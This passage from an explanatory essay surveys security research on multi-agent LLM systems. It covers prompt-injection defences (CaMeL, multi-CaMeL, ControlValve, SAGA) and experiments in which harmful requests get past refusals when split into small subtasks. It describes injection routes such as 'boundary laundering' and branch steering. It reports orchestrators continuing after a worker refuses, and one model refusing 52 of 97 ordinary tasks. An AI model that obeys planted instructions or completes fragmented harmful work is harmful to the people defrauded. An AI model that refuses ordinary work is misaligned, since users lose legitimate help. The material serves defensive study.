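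Anand and Pappas (2026), in *Resilient Consensus in Agentic AI*, tried a similar game with fifteen honest agents running a small Llama model. They counted a run as successful if the honest agents ended on the same number, whatever it was. In theory, such a group can tolerate seven hostile agents. In one set of ten runs with two hostile agents, it reached agreement only once.

A simple program fixed this by sorting the proposals and discarding the highest and lowest few before each honest agent saw them. With this filter, the agents agreed in nearly every run, even when Anand and Pappas overestimated how many hostile agents there were. But the hostile agents had orders to push towards the extremes, which the filter removes. Anand and Pappas acknowledge that a cleverer attacker could propose numbers within the honest range.

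It is much harder to say which of several payment plans is extreme than to sort numbers. *Robust Multi-Agent LLMs under Byzantine Faults* (2026) proposes that each agent judge and filter its peers' answers for itself, then refine its own answer. Some earlier methods give more weight to agents that report high confidence, but a hostile agent can fake that confidence.

Some agreement methods put one agent in charge of each round, so several malicious leaders in a row can keep the group from deciding. *Byzantine-Robust Decentralized Coordination of LLM Agents* (Jo, 2025) describes a system without a leader. Worker agents all answer at once, and separate evaluators score the answers. The system combines the scores in a way that limits the influence of dishonest evaluators. But if the evaluators share a model, they may also share its errors.

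The experiments by Berdoz and colleagues and by Anand and Pappas used small models, and the strongest models of 2026 might do much better. Still, the filter's success suggests that a group of agents should leave as much of the agreement procedure as possible to ordinary software.

### Does a centre come back?

Critics can object that removing the orchestrator leaves other central components in place, such as a shared board. AgentNet's first step compares a task with every agent's capability vector, so some component, such as a registry, has to hold all the vectors. An attacker who could edit that component might steer invoices to a hostile agent.

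Supporters of distributed control can reply that a registry is less dangerous than an orchestrator, because it helps agents find one another but doesn't control what they do. In PANDA, each agent keeps its own partial list of the others and updates it as agents join and leave, so the system doesn't need a central registry.

Trust is harder to distribute. A PANDA agent can start its chain of certificates from itself or from the network's founders. Laws and Nita-Rotaru compared the two in a network of 1,000 agents with five founders, allowing chains of up to three certificates. Agents that started from the founders trusted nearly 70% of the network, while those that started from themselves trusted about 10%. The wider reach requires everyone to trust the same five founders, and an attacker who stole one founder's key could certify impostors. Over 99% of the agents that members trusted were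 still running, but the test did not measure whether they were honest.

The language model may be the hardest central component to remove. Agents with different owners can all depend on one company's model, and an outage there would stop them all at once. A group could use models from several companies, but that would take more work to set up and test. In Laws and Nita-Rotaru's experiments, every agent ran on GPT-5.4-mini, and the crash test removed individual agents but left that model running.

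## The case for enforcing permissions outside the agents

Agents built on the same model can share its weaknesses, so some researchers care less about where planning happens than about what controls permission to act. They want ordinary software that planted text cannot manipulate, such as the gateway in front of the firm's payment agent, to decide what each agent may do. Every action must pass through this software, called a policy enforcement point, which allows or refuses it by fixed rules. On this view, planning can be central or distributed as long as the enforcement is sound.

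In *Design Patterns for Securing LLM Agents against Prompt Injections*, Beurer-Kellner, Buesser and colleagues (2025) argue for enforcing permissions outside the agents because the alternatives are weak. Training a model to resist planted instructions, or having another model screen what it reads, only makes attacks harder. Developers can also ask a person to confirm each sensitive action, but tired or overloaded people approve things they shouldn't. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues doubt that general-purpose agents can offer reliable guarantees while both the agents and their defences depend on current language models. They would rather build agents that can do less. Once an agent has read untrusted text, the design should prevent that text from triggering a harmful action.

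One of their examples is an agent that searches a folder for this month's invoices and emails them to the accounts department. In a careless design, instructions hidden in a malicious file could make the agent read other files and send them to the attacker. In the safer design, a separate model with no dangerous tools reads each file and returns only true or false to indicate whether it is an invoice. The worst a malicious file can then do is cause the model to misclassify it as an invoice, which gains the attacker no more than writing a real invoice would.

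### CaMeL: planning before reading

Most tasks need more from a document than a yes or no. CaMeL, which Debenedetti, Shumailov and colleagues introduced in *Defeating Prompt Injections by Design* (2025), lets an agent use what it reads without letting that text change the plan. Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues (2026), in *Can CaMeLs Talk?*, describe the design, which works like this:

1. A planning model receives the user's request and descriptions of the available tools. From these alone, it writes a short Python program for the task.
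2. An interpreter, which is ordinary software, runs the program.
3. When the program has to make sense of untrusted text, it passes the text to a second model that has no tools. The answer goes into a variable that the planning model never sees.
4. The interpreter labels every value with where it came from and which other values went into it.
5. Before each tool call, the interpreter checks those labels against the security policies and refuses any call that breaks one.

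Suppose the clerk asks a single agent, holding all the firm's tools, to pay the latest invoice from Acme Paper. The planning model might write something like this:

```
email   = read_latest_email(from = "Acme Paper")
invoice = ask_second_model("Find the amount and account number", email)
order   = find_order("Acme Paper")
if invoice.amount == order.amount:
    send_payment(invoice.account, invoice.amount)
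```

If the email contains a hidden instruction to send the firm's supplier list to a stranger, the instruction has no effect, because the second model cannot send anything and no line of the program sends the list.

A fraudster could still put a false account number in the email. The program would then follow its plan exactly and pay the wrong person. To prevent this, the firm needs a policy, such as one that makes `send_payment` accept only account numbers from the firm's own supplier register. Under that policy, the interpreter would refuse the payment above because the account number came from an email. The planning model would have to write a program that looks up the number in the register instead.

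CaMeL therefore offers two kinds of protection. The fixed program provides control-flow integrity, meaning planted text can't add steps to the plan. The labels and policies restrict what data may go into each step. *On the Relative Security of Prompt Injection* (2026) uses formal proofs to distinguish the two. With a fixed plan, planted text can't add tool calls and can only make an answer wrong, but a wrong answer can still do damage. In one example, the second model copies private notes into a reply, which the plan then sends. A monitor that checks labels can stop that reply.

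A subtler leak is possible when labels track data but not the choices a program makes based on it. Suppose the firm's program sends a supplier one of two standard replies, depending on whether the second model answers yes or no, and the model can see both confidential notes and the supplier's email. Someone could plant an instruction to answer yes only if the notes mention a dispute. Neither reply contains anything confidential, but which one arrives reveals to the supplier whether the notes mention a dispute. Peters-Gill and colleagues acknowledge that CaMeL's interpreter can miss some dependencies of this kind.

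### When one agent instructs another

Giving every agent its own copy of CaMeL does not make the group safe. Peters-Gill and colleagues showed this with an orchestrator, a database agent and a notification agent. The user asked for a summary of all job applicants to be sent to a colleague on Slack, but the database contained a planted instruction to send the same data to an outside email address.

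The orchestrator and the database agent followed their programs. But the orchestrator included the summary in its instruction to the notification agent, and an agent in such a system treats its superior's instruction as the user's request. The notification agent's planning model therefore treated the planted text as a trusted instruction and wrote a program that also emailed the data to the outsider. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this boundary laundering. The firm would have the same problem if its orchestrator told the payment agent to pay an invoice and included the invoice's full text.

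They also proved that the weakness is general, assuming that a user can ask an agent to use any of its tools and to base a later call on the result of an earlier one. Suppose one agent in a hierarchy can read untrusted text. If it has a subordinate, some request will lead it to build the subordinate's instructions from what it read. If it has only a superior, the superior can ask it to read something and then call it again with an instruction built from the answer. Either way, untrusted text can shape an agent's plan. The proof shows that some request exposes the weakness, so a firm whose agents handle only a few fixed requests might never encounter it.

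The proposed remedy, multi-CaMeL, splits each message between agents into two parts. The receiving agent's planning model can read the first part, a plain instruction, but only the running program can use the second, which holds values such as an amount or an account number. The interpreter blocks any instruction that depends on something a tool returned, and values keep their labels when they pass between agents. The firm's orchestrator could tell the payment agent to pay the attached amount to the attached account without the payment agent's planning model reading any of the invoice.

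To test this, Peters-Gill and colleagues adapted AgentDojo, a benchmark with 97 ordinary tasks in office work, banking, Slack and travel, and 35 attacker goals. They divided the tools in each setting among two to four agents under an orchestrator. They made 949 attack attempts on each model in each arrangement, and the table shows the share that succeeded.

| Model | No CaMeL | CaMeL on each agent | Multi-CaMeL |
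|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4.1 | 36.1% | 0.5% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 24.6% | 0.4% | 0.0% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash Lite | 2.1% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 1.5% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| GPT-5.5 | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Average | 12.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |

Every attack that got past individual CaMeL used boundary laundering, which supports the explanation, but almost all the improvement came from two older models. GPT-5.5 resisted every attack without help, although Peters-Gill and colleagues warn that attackers who adapt to their target have succeeded against every leading model in a large public competition. Claude Fable 5 refused 52 of the 97 ordinary tasks when nobody was attacking, so some of its resistance may simply have been refusal. The tests ran without security policies, so they measured only the protection from fixed plans. One of the researchers, Shumailov, had helped create CaMeL.

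### What CaMeL costs

CaMeL's main drawback is that agents complete fewer tasks. On a second benchmark, with 112 industrial maintenance tasks, giving each agent CaMeL lowered the share of tasks completed by 21.6 percentage points on average, and by 13.4 points for the two strongest models. Multi-CaMeL's two-part messages lowered it by a further 3.2 points on average, and by less than one point for the strongest models. If that trend continues, these losses will shrink as models improve.

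Most of the failures happened because the planning model had to fix its plan before seeing any data. An ordinary agent can add a step when it finds it needs one, but a CaMeL agent can follow only the paths already in its program. In some runs, a subordinate had no data for the requested dates and returned data for nearby ones, and the superior's program continued with the wrong figures. At the firm, a program written to look up one order might fail on an invoice that covers two.

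Results elsewhere are less favourable. *The Devil is in the Context* (2026) tested defences against newly generated attacks. CaMeL reduced the attack success rate from 17.5% to 2.5%, the lowest of any defence tested, but completed only 27.5% of tasks. PromptArmor, a rival defence, allowed 7.5% of attacks and completed 90% of tasks. CaMeL also uses more computing. *Indirect Prompt Injections* (2025) reports that, with a GPT-4o model from 2024, the typical AgentDojo task took 2.8 times as many input tokens and 2.7 times as many output tokens with CaMeL as with no defence.

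Whether this is worthwhile depends on the job. A firm might accept having a clerk finish many of the payments by hand if the alternative is three times as many successful frauds. The same trade-off would be much harder to justify for an agent that only searches a product catalogue.

### ControlValve: fixing the order of calls

ControlValve (Jha and colleagues, 2025) defends against control-flow hijacking by fixing the permitted sequences of calls between agents before a run starts.

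The firm could use a rule of this kind to stop the ledger agent from skipping the approval step in a hop-by-hop run. The rule could let the ledger agent call the approval agent, or return the invoice to the mail agent if a page is missing, but never call the payment agent. The program that enforces the rule needs only a record of the last call and a list of what may follow it, and instructions in an email cannot make it allow a call that isn't on the list.

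Planted text can still do harm without changing the sequence. Beurer-Kellner and colleagues illustrate this with a related method they call plan-then-execute. A user asks an agent to send today's schedule to his boss, and the agent commits to reading the calendar and then emailing the boss. An instruction planted in the calendar can't add a step or change the recipient, but it can rewrite the whole email. At the firm, the agents could run in the right order and the approval agent could still consider a false amount.

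Someone also has to choose the permitted sequences. A short list will block unusual but legitimate invoices, while a long one gives an attacker more routes. A list of any length takes away some of the freedom that leads people to choose hop-by-hop delegation.

### SAGA: permission that runs out

CaMeL governs what an agent does with the text it reads, and ControlValve governs the order of calls. SAGA governs which agents may contact each other at all, and it is meant for agents with different owners. Syros, Suri and colleagues (2025), in *SAGA*, describe a central registry, the Provider, that grants access but does not carry the conversation:

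1. A person registers with the Provider, which uses an outside identity service to confirm that the applicant is a real human.
2. The person registers each agent, along with its address, its cryptographic keys and a contact policy. The policy lists which agents may contact this one and how many one-time keys each may receive. The person also supplies a stock of those keys.
3. An agent that wants to contact another asks the Provider. If the other agent's policy allows it, the Provider hands over the contact details and a single one-time key.
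4. The two agents use that key to agree on a shared secret. The receiving agent then issues a token that carries an expiry time and a maximum number of requests, and that works only for this sender.
5. The sender attaches the token to each request, and the receiver checks it without involving the Provider. When the token runs out, the sender must go back for another one-time key.

A SAGA token is a credential that limits who can use it, with which agent, for how long and how often, whereas an ordinary password works for anyone who steals it until somebody changes it.

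Suppose the payment agent's policy allows the approval agent five one-time keys and every other agent none, and each key yields a token that covers ten requests. An attacker who takes over the ledger agent cannot contact the payment agent. An attacker who takes over the approval agent can send at most 50 requests before the firm has to supply more keys. This limits the damage, but 50 fraudulent payments could still ruin a small firm, so the firm has to set the number of keys and requests carefully.

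A tighter limit costs time. Syros and colleagues calculate the delay as:

delay = (round trip to the Provider + cryptography) × ⌈requests ÷ requests per token⌉

The brackets ⌈ ⌉ mean rounding up. If each token covers ten requests, an agent needs ten trips to the Provider to make 100 requests. A token that covers all 100 needs only one trip, but it lets a captured agent make 100 requests before the next check. The cryptography takes only about 7 milliseconds per trip.

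Syros and colleagues tested SAGA against eight kinds of attack. It blocked seven, including attempts to use an expired token, use a token stolen from another agent, impersonate a registered agent and register new agents without a human. In the eighth, a hostile agent had a valid token, so SAGA let it in and could only enforce the token's limits. These results confirm that the checks work as designed. But all eight attacks were attempts to gain access, so they offer no evidence about how SAGA handles an agent that has proper access and lies.

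SAGA added only 0.165 seconds to tasks that took between 28 and 365 seconds, with agents in Asia and Europe, a Provider on the US west coast and ten requests per token. The agents completed all three sample tasks, which were scheduling a meeting, preparing an expense report and writing a blog post.

### Guarding the registry

SAGA's security rests on the assumption that the Provider follows the rules. A registry that grants access has more power than one that only helps agents find each other, and Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru (2026), in *Attacks and Mitigations for Distributed Governance of Agentic AI under Byzantine Adversaries*, examined what an attacker could do with it. Two of them had helped to design SAGA. They describe six kinds of attack:

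- keeping legitimate users out
- admitting users without checking that they are real people
- stealing email addresses and passwords
- ignoring owners who try to change or revoke their agents
- giving unauthorised agents extra one-time keys
- blocking communication that the policies allow

Some damage from a break-in can remain after engineers have repaired the Provider. SAGA allows each person only one account, so someone whose registration was corrupted may still be locked out.

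Ordinary backup copies of the registry help when a machine crashes, but not when it sends false information. Laws, Oprea and Nita-Rotaru therefore built a version of SAGA in which several copies must agree on every operation, using an agreement method that tolerates Byzantine faults. It prevented all six kinds of attack, but could handle only about 1% as many of the most common requests as the original SAGA.

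Defences that aim to detect cheating use less capacity. An operator can monitor the Provider's network, machines and database, which left about 95% of the original capacity available. The owners can instead run auditing agents that send test requests and check the answers, which left about 85%. Both cover most kinds of attack, but an attacker may do some harm before anyone notices, and monitoring also requires trust in the operator. A mixed design reserves the protection that uses more capacity for the most sensitive agents, which for the firm would be the approval and payment agents.

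### What governments advise

In May 2026, six cyber agencies from Australia, the United States, Canada, New Zealand and the United Kingdom jointly issued *Careful adoption of agentic AI services* (Australian Signals Directorate, 2026). One of its scenarios closely resembles the firm's situation. An organisation gives a procurement agent broad access to its financial systems, email and contracts, and reviews those permissions only when it first deploys the agent. Other agents come to trust the procurement agent's output. An attacker then compromises a minor tool that the agent uses, and through it changes contracts and approves payments. The logs look normal because every action carries a trusted agent's identity. Security specialists call such an agent a confused deputy because the attacker tricks it into using authority that the attacker lacks.

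In another scenario, a customer support agent keeps using permissions that the system checked only at start-up. An attacker compromises a scheduling component and uses those old permissions to reach account information, then moves on to the billing and refund agents because the agents are poorly isolated from one another.

The agencies blame excessive access, stale permissions, static or shared keys and poor separation between agents. A firm can make all these mistakes with or without an orchestrator, and SAGA's expiring tokens address at least two of them. The guidance also recommends giving each agent its own identity and continuously authenticating its interactions, according to the law firm A&O Shearman's *CISA and ASD's ACSC publish joint guidance on securing agentic AI systems*.

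Even with these controls, the agencies tell organisations to use agents only for low-risk and non-sensitive tasks. By that standard, the firm could let agents read invoices and match them to orders, but a person should send the payments.

American standards are at an earlier stage. In February 2026 the National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) released a draft concept paper, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization*. In it, NIST asks how organisations should identify, authenticate and control agents that act with little supervision, and proposes a project to adapt existing identity systems to them (Biometric Update, *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*). The paper drew over 600 formal responses (Galluzzo, *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity*, 2026). NIST has published a summary of the comments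 and accepts further feedback on a rolling basis (NIST project page, *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization*).

### Where permissions run out

Enforcement software applies whatever rules people give it, including bad ones. The firm's policy of paying only accounts in its supplier register fails if an employee has already updated the register based on a forged letter. There is also no standard set of policies to copy. Peters-Gill and colleagues left policies out of their experiments partly because the results would have depended on an arbitrary selection.

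Even perfect rules can't stop an agent from doing its permitted job badly. Laws and colleagues, in their work on hop-by-hop systems, point out that limits on an agent's authority do not establish whether it carries out its task faithfully. A compromised ledger agent needs no extra permission to report a match where there is none. The firm can catch the false report only by checking it against the orders themselves, which a simple program could do, or by having someone review the work later.

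Other tasks don't suit a fixed plan because the right next step depends on what the agent reads. If the clerk asks an agent to deal with a supplier's email, the planning model can't predict whether it will contain an invoice, a complaint or a change of address. The model can write a branch for each case it anticipates, but planted text can then influence which branch the program takes. Peters-Gill and colleagues call this branch steering, and CaMeL permits it. Each added branch makes the agent more useful but also gives an attacker another option.

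These limits qualify the claim that planning can be either central or distributed. Peters-Gill and colleagues tested multi-CaMeL only in hierarchies, where each agent has one superior, and left peer-to-peer systems, shared boards and loops to future work. Laws and colleagues note that existing enforcement points rely on a central mediator, which hop-by-hop systems lack. SAGA works without an orchestrator, but it regulates contact between agents, not what they tell each other. For now, the strongest tested protection against planted text suits central planning better than distributed planning.

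Checks on a single resource, such as the gateway in front of the bank account, transfer more easily to systems whose agents have several owners, because each owner can guard what it controls, such as the bank's transfers or the supplier's records. A rule that spans owners, such as requiring the firm's approval before the bank pays, is harder to enforce because the bank would have to agree to check for that approval and be able to recognise a genuine one.

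## Whether dividing a harmful request hides it from the agents

Permissions do little against a malicious user who asks only for things the rules allow. The clerk needs only routine steps from the firm's agents to get a company he secretly owns paid for work it never did. The remaining obstacle is that an agent might refuse, because developers train language models to refuse harmful requests. An agent that reads the clerk's whole plan has a fair chance of recognising the fraud.

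An orchestrator could split the same plan into a series of ordinary jobs. The mail agent writes up an invoice from the details it receives, the ledger agent adds a supplier to the register, and the payment agent pays an approved bill. An agent that sees only its own job has little reason to object, even if every agent is honest and uncompromised. In a hop-by-hop run, the clerk's original request travels with the task, so each agent can judge it. If hiding the request is what lets harmful tasks through, a star should complete more of them than an arrangement in which every agent can read the request.

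### Testing the same requests on different teams

Hagag and colleagues, whose paper appeared at ICML 2026, a leading machine-learning conference, tested this with three sets of harmful requests that other researchers had written for single agents:

- **Browser.** 100 tasks on mock websites, including phishing, fraud and defamation.
- **Code.** 160 requests to write malicious software, such as ransomware and spyware.
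- **Desktop.** 44 tasks done with a mouse and keyboard, including harassment and forging identity documents.

The experiments covered 13 arrangements of agents, varying how the agents divided the work, who could message whom, and what each agent could see of the others' work. GPT-4o ran in all three environments. Five other models attempted the browser tasks, two of those also attempted the desktop tasks, and one attempted the code tasks. The agents' instructions said nothing about safety, so any refusal came from the model's own training.

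The main comparison used teams of four specialists. In the browser, one agent clicked, one filled in forms, one scrolled and one opened pages. For code, the agents designed, wrote, reviewed and tested the program. The star added an orchestrator, the only agent that received the user's request. The specialists kept no memory between calls and saw only the orchestrator's current instruction. In the mesh, any agent could hand work to any other, so the mesh is closer to hop-by-hop delegation than to PANDA's elections.

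One browser task was to send a phishing email in the name of a supplier. GPT-4o refused when it worked alone. As an orchestrator, the same model told one specialist to fill in the recipient, subject and message, and another to click "Send". Neither specialist refused, and the email went out.

The table gives the share of harmful requests that GPT-4o carried out in full.

| Environment | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
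|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| Code | 9.4% | 17.5% | 42.5% | 20.6% |
| Desktop | 4.5% | 9.1% | 15.9% | 13.6% |

Only the browser results fit the prediction. The star was the most dangerous team there but the least dangerous in the other two environments, where the chain was the most dangerous. Hagag and colleagues suggest that the chain's order of designing, coding, reviewing and testing looks so much like normal engineering that a harmful request passes for a legitimate specification. GPT-4o refused 84.4% of the code requests at the planning stage when it worked alone, but only 8.1% in the chain.

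The single agent completed two desktop tasks, the star four, the chain seven and the mesh six, which is too few to rank the teams. If the runs were independent, chance would produce a gap as large as the one between the single agent and the chain about one time in six. A language model judged the outcomes, and when the researchers spot-checked a tenth of the logs they had not already reviewed, 7% of the scores were wrong. They corrected the errors they found, but some probably remain in the unchecked logs, so gaps of a few percentage points mean little anywhere in these results.

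### The orchestrator had read the whole request

GPT-4o completed fewer harmful browser tasks when an orchestrator directed a single worker than it did alone, so adding an orchestrator did not by itself make the system more dangerous. The number of harmful tasks completed changed sharply once the orchestrator had specialists to direct.

| GPT-4o arrangement | Browser: refused in planning | Browser: completed | Code: refused in planning | Code: completed |
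|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 75% | 10% | 84.4% | 9.4% |
| Orchestrator, one worker, rough plan | 94% | 5% | 53.1% | 14.4% |
| Orchestrator, one worker, detailed plan | 90% | 5% | 47.5% | 23.1% |
| Orchestrator, one worker, one step at a time | 82% | 3% | 37.5% | 25.0% |
| Orchestrator, two specialists | 40% | 38% | 14.4% | 25.6% |
| Orchestrator, three specialists | 43% | 27% | 13.8% | 23.8% |
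| Orchestrator, four specialists | 45% | 31% | 25.6% | 17.5% |

Hagag and colleagues attribute the rise to fragmentation, in which each specialist sees too little of the task to recognise the harm, but this can be only part of the explanation. The orchestrator received the full request in every arrangement, yet it refused 94% of browser requests when it had one worker and 45% when it had four specialists. Something about running a team made the orchestrator itself less likely to refuse. Its instructions were to choose which specialist should act next and give it a specific order, so perhaps it focused on the next step and overlooked the purpose of the request. The experiment can't confirm this, because the orchestrator's instructions changed along with the team.

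Fragmentation does help explain what happened after planning. With four browser specialists, 55 requests got past the orchestrator, and the specialists stopped only two. In the code tasks, 119 got past, and the specialists stopped about 51. An instruction to click a button reveals little about the overall request, whereas an instruction to write part of a program that floods a target with traffic may still look suspicious. The desktop specialists also worked with clicks and keystrokes, but they stopped 9 of the 16 requests that reached them. Each could take a screenshot, which may have supplied some of the missing context.

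The browser team with two specialists did slightly better than the single agent on legitimate tasks (95.2% against 92.9%), but it also completed 3.8 times as many harmful ones. A firm that tested the two systems only on legitimate tasks would therefore have picked the more dangerous one.

### Is it the mesh or the view?

The mesh's 7% in the browser may not be due to distributed control, because the mesh agents could also see the whole request, while the star's specialists could not. Separating the two effects would require a star whose orchestrator forwards the user's words to every specialist, or a mesh that hides those words, and the experiments included neither. In their summary of the work, Hagag, Anderson and colleagues (2026) acknowledge that they cannot yet isolate the effect of visibility. They had expected architecture to shift the results in the same direction everywhere and say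 they still can't fully explain why it didn't.

According to the summary, the mesh was also the only multi-agent browser system safer than the single agent. The paper's figures contradict this, since all three orchestrators with one worker completed 3% to 5% of the harmful tasks. For GPT-4o in the browser, the safest systems had a central planner.

The memory experiments count against another possible explanation for the mesh's low figure, that it was worse at completing tasks in general. The mesh finished 34 of 42 legitimate browser tasks, while the star finished 41. When every agent could see the full history of the others' actions, observations and reasoning, the mesh also finished 41, but its harmful completions rose only from 7% to 8%.

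The same experiments offer a rough test of whether more context leads to more refusals. These are GPT-4o's completed harmful tasks with private and with shared memory:

| Environment | Star, private | Star, shared | Mesh, private | Mesh, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Browser | 31% | 33% | 7% | 8% |
| Code | 17.5% | 23.8% | 20.6% | 15.0% |
| Desktop | 9.1% | 9.1% | 13.6% | 18.2% |

Sharing all context with the agents didn't make the star safer in any environment, which suggests that missing context wasn't the only reason its specialists failed to refuse. The mesh became safer on code tasks, where its agents refused more often after planning, but less safe on desktop tasks. Most of these changes are small. The paper counts two of the six combinations as worse and three as unaffected, whereas the summary counts four as slightly worse and one as unchanged.

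A specialist that reads a long record of clicks may still not learn why the user wanted them, and if no other agent questioned the earlier steps, the next one could even look normal. Hagag and colleagues suggest that shared memory can either expose a harmful pattern or supply material that helps carry out the harm, depending on the model and the task. Letting every agent at the firm read the full log might help with ordinary work, but there is no good reason to expect it to catch the clerk.

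### How much depends on the model

The choice of model made a larger difference than the arrangement. These are the completed harmful tasks in the browser, where all six models ran:

| Model | Single agent | Star | Chain | Mesh |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 10% | 31% | 16% | 7% |
| GPT-5.4 | 0% | 3% | 0% | 0% |
| GPT-5-mini | 2% | 2% | 0% | 0% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 1% | 1% | 3% | 5% |
| Qwen3-VL | 9% | 37% | 21% | 20% |
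| Llama 70B | 27% | 35% | 26% | 36% |

Only GPT-4o and Qwen3-VL did clearly better in the mesh than in the star. Llama did equally badly in both, and the remaining models completed too few harmful tasks for the differences to matter.

GPT-5.4 completed at most 3% of the harmful browser requests and 1.2% of the harmful code requests in any arrangement. On the desktop, it completed 11.4% of the harmful requests alone and between 6.8% and 15.9% in teams. Greater skill may partly explain the higher desktop rates. As a single agent, GPT-5.4 could do 42% of the legitimate desktop tasks, while GPT-4o could do 2%, so GPT-4o may have been unable to complete some of the harmful desktop requests rather than unwilling.

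Counting only completed tasks also makes GPT-5.4 look safer than it was in one case. When its orchestrator gave a single browser worker a detailed plan, the system took at least one harmful action on 28% of the requests but finished only 3%. Stopping halfway may prevent the damage from a phishing email, but a payment agent that has sent the first of three fraudulent transfers has already lost money.

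### The same agent with different wording

*The Blind Spot of Agent Safety* (Ding, Zhai and colleagues, 2026) tests task splitting more directly by comparing an agent working alone with the same agent working under an orchestrator. The agents operate a computer on 300 tasks in which the user's instruction is innocent but following it causes harm. An agent might, for example, open a phishing email and run the attached script. Claude 4.5 Sonnet did something harmful in at least one of three runs on 73.0% of the tasks when it worked alone, and on 92.7% when it operated the screen under a GPT-5 orchestrator.

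To find out why, Ding and colleagues picked 43 tasks that Sonnet had consistently refused alone but that the team of agents had never refused. They gave Sonnet, working alone again, either the user's instruction or the orchestrator's list of subtasks. It did harm on 27.9% of the tasks when given the original instruction and 79.1% when given the subtasks. They then asked Sonnet to work out from the subtasks what the user had wanted, and used its answer as the instruction. Sonnet did harm on 86.1% of the tasks with this new instruction.

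In this test Sonnet saw the entire list and lacked only the user's own description of the job. Rewriting a request as a series of small steps can therefore remove the clue that prompts a refusal, even if one agent sees every step. This may be why shared memory made so little difference in the star networks of Hagag and colleagues. The 51-point gap is probably larger than it would be on typical tasks, because the researchers chose tasks on which Sonnet and the team had already behaved differently.

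The size of the steps also affected how often the orchestrator refused. Ding and colleagues tested 80 tasks, limiting how much the orchestrator could delegate at once. When each subtask allowed only two actions, it refused five tasks. When it had to delegate the whole job at once, it refused 15, apparently because it had to spell out the full plan, but 15 refusals out of 80 is still a weak defence. It also sometimes replaced a harmful subtask with a safe one or stopped short of an irreversible step, which it never did with the smallest subtasks. GPT-4o followed a similar pattern in the browser and code experiments, refusing less often during planning as its orders to a single worker became more detailed.

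### Refusals that do not stop the run

A system can also continue with a harmful request after one of its agents has recognised and refused it. In November 2025, Microsoft researchers looked for such failures by comparing a single agent with five multi-agent designs, all running GPT-4o. Three of the designs had a central orchestrator: Magentic (the ledger-keeping design described earlier), one built with the LangGraph toolkit and one built with the OpenAI Agents toolkit. The other two, Swarm and a second LangGraph design, were decentralised. The researchers graded each run by how far the system went with the harmful request, and the table gives the share of runs that reached the most harmful grade.

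| Design | RedCode (running risky code) | ASB (misusing tools) | SafeArena (misusing websites) | AgentHarm (openly harmful requests) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single agent | 62.5% | 81.5% | 46.0% | 57.3% |
| Magentic, central | 83.7% | 92.5% | 33.6% | 29.0% |
| LangGraph, central | 52.8% | 75.6% | 16.8% | 19.0% |
| OpenAI Agents, central | 69.8% | 70.7% | not reported | 20.5% |
| Swarm, decentralised | 73.0% | 99.0% | 15.9% | 65.9% |
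| LangGraph, decentralised | 24.5% | 84.0% | 17.6% | 27.6% |

The researchers conclude that decentralised systems do better on tasks that depend heavily on context, probably because each agent sees the full context and can refuse on its own. They add that this doesn't hold for every kind of task. Both decentralised designs beat Magentic on SafeArena and RedCode, but the central LangGraph design matched them on SafeArena. On AgentHarm the result reversed, with Swarm completing 65.9% of the harmful requests, compared with 19% to 29% for the central designs.

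One of those AgentHarm figures must be wrong, because the percentages reported for the OpenAI Agents design's four grades add up to 113.4% instead of 100%. If the figures for the three lower grades are right, the design completed about 7% of the requests rather than 20.5%. Either figure is far below Swarm's, so the error doesn't affect the reversal.

The fairest comparison is between the two LangGraph designs, because they share a toolkit. Removing the orchestrator cut the number of harmful runs by more than half on RedCode, barely changed it on SafeArena, and raised it somewhat on the other two benchmarks.

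The logs show that when Magentic's planner refused to write a plan, the system had no rule for stopping, so it called the next agent anyway. On AgentHarm, the planners in the other two central designs ended 79% and 87% of runs. Magentic's planner ended 3%, and the system's workers stopped another 52%. Relying on workers to stop a run is risky because one may act before another refuses.

Magentic also shows how small instructions can hide a harmful request. One SafeArena task was to set up an online forum for attacking a well-known actor. Magentic's orchestrator gave its web agent single actions, such as opening a page, and the agent carried them out. The orchestrator in the central LangGraph design gave its web agent the whole task, and the agent refused. Across SafeArena, no agent objected in 66% of Magentic's runs, compared with 30% for central LangGraph.

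Less often, a worker refused and the orchestrator found another way to continue. On RedCode this happened in 4.7% of Magentic's runs and 1.4% of central LangGraph's, including cases where the refusal came too late to matter. Once a request got past the planner, Magentic's orchestrator also followed the plan without checking again whether the task was acceptable.

These are faults in particular programs, and a developer can fix several of them without changing the arrangement. At the firm, ordinary software could end the run whenever any agent refuses and send the case to a manager. A mistaken refusal would then delay an honest supplier's payment, but that is a minor harm if refusals are rare.

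### When the user does the splitting

GPT-5.4's strong results depended on an agent seeing the whole harmful request. In most of its browser teams, it refused over 90% of the requests before any work began. A careful attacker can avoid that check by splitting the task beforehand and submitting the parts separately.

Kothamasu, Smith and Yadav (2026), in *Hidden in Plain Sight*, tested this with 253 harmful office tasks. More than a fifth were financial crimes, such as tampering with invoices. A language model divided each task into three to nine parts so that no instruction contained both an action and the details that made it harmful. One agent then did the parts in order, with its conversation history wiped after each one, as if the requests had come from different accounts. Only the changes it had already made to files and databases connected one part to the next. Three screening models,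 each shown one part at a time, judged about 97% of the parts harmless.

The seven models tested included GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 5, both newer than GPT-5.4. Six of the seven refused 88.3% to 96.4% of the tasks when given them whole, but only 5.5% to 16.6% when given them in parts. These six made every change the attacker wanted in at most 2.8% of the whole tasks, compared with 42.7% to 68.3% of the divided ones. Most of the remaining failures were mistakes, such as using a service incorrectly, rather than refusals. GPT-5.6 Sol completed fewer of the divided tasks than the smaller GPT-5-mini, but Kothamasu and colleagues attribute this to overthinking.

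These tests show that newer models with strong refusal training remain vulnerable when no agent receives the whole request. They used one agent at a time, so they don't compare a star with a mesh. A mesh would not protect against split requests like these, because forwarding the original request to every agent doesn't help when that request is already a fragment.

A system could keep each user's recent requests and judge them together. Kothamasu and colleagues point out that an attacker can get around this by using several accounts or models. That is harder inside a firm, where the clerk has one login that identifies him to the accounts system.

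### What the firm should show its agents

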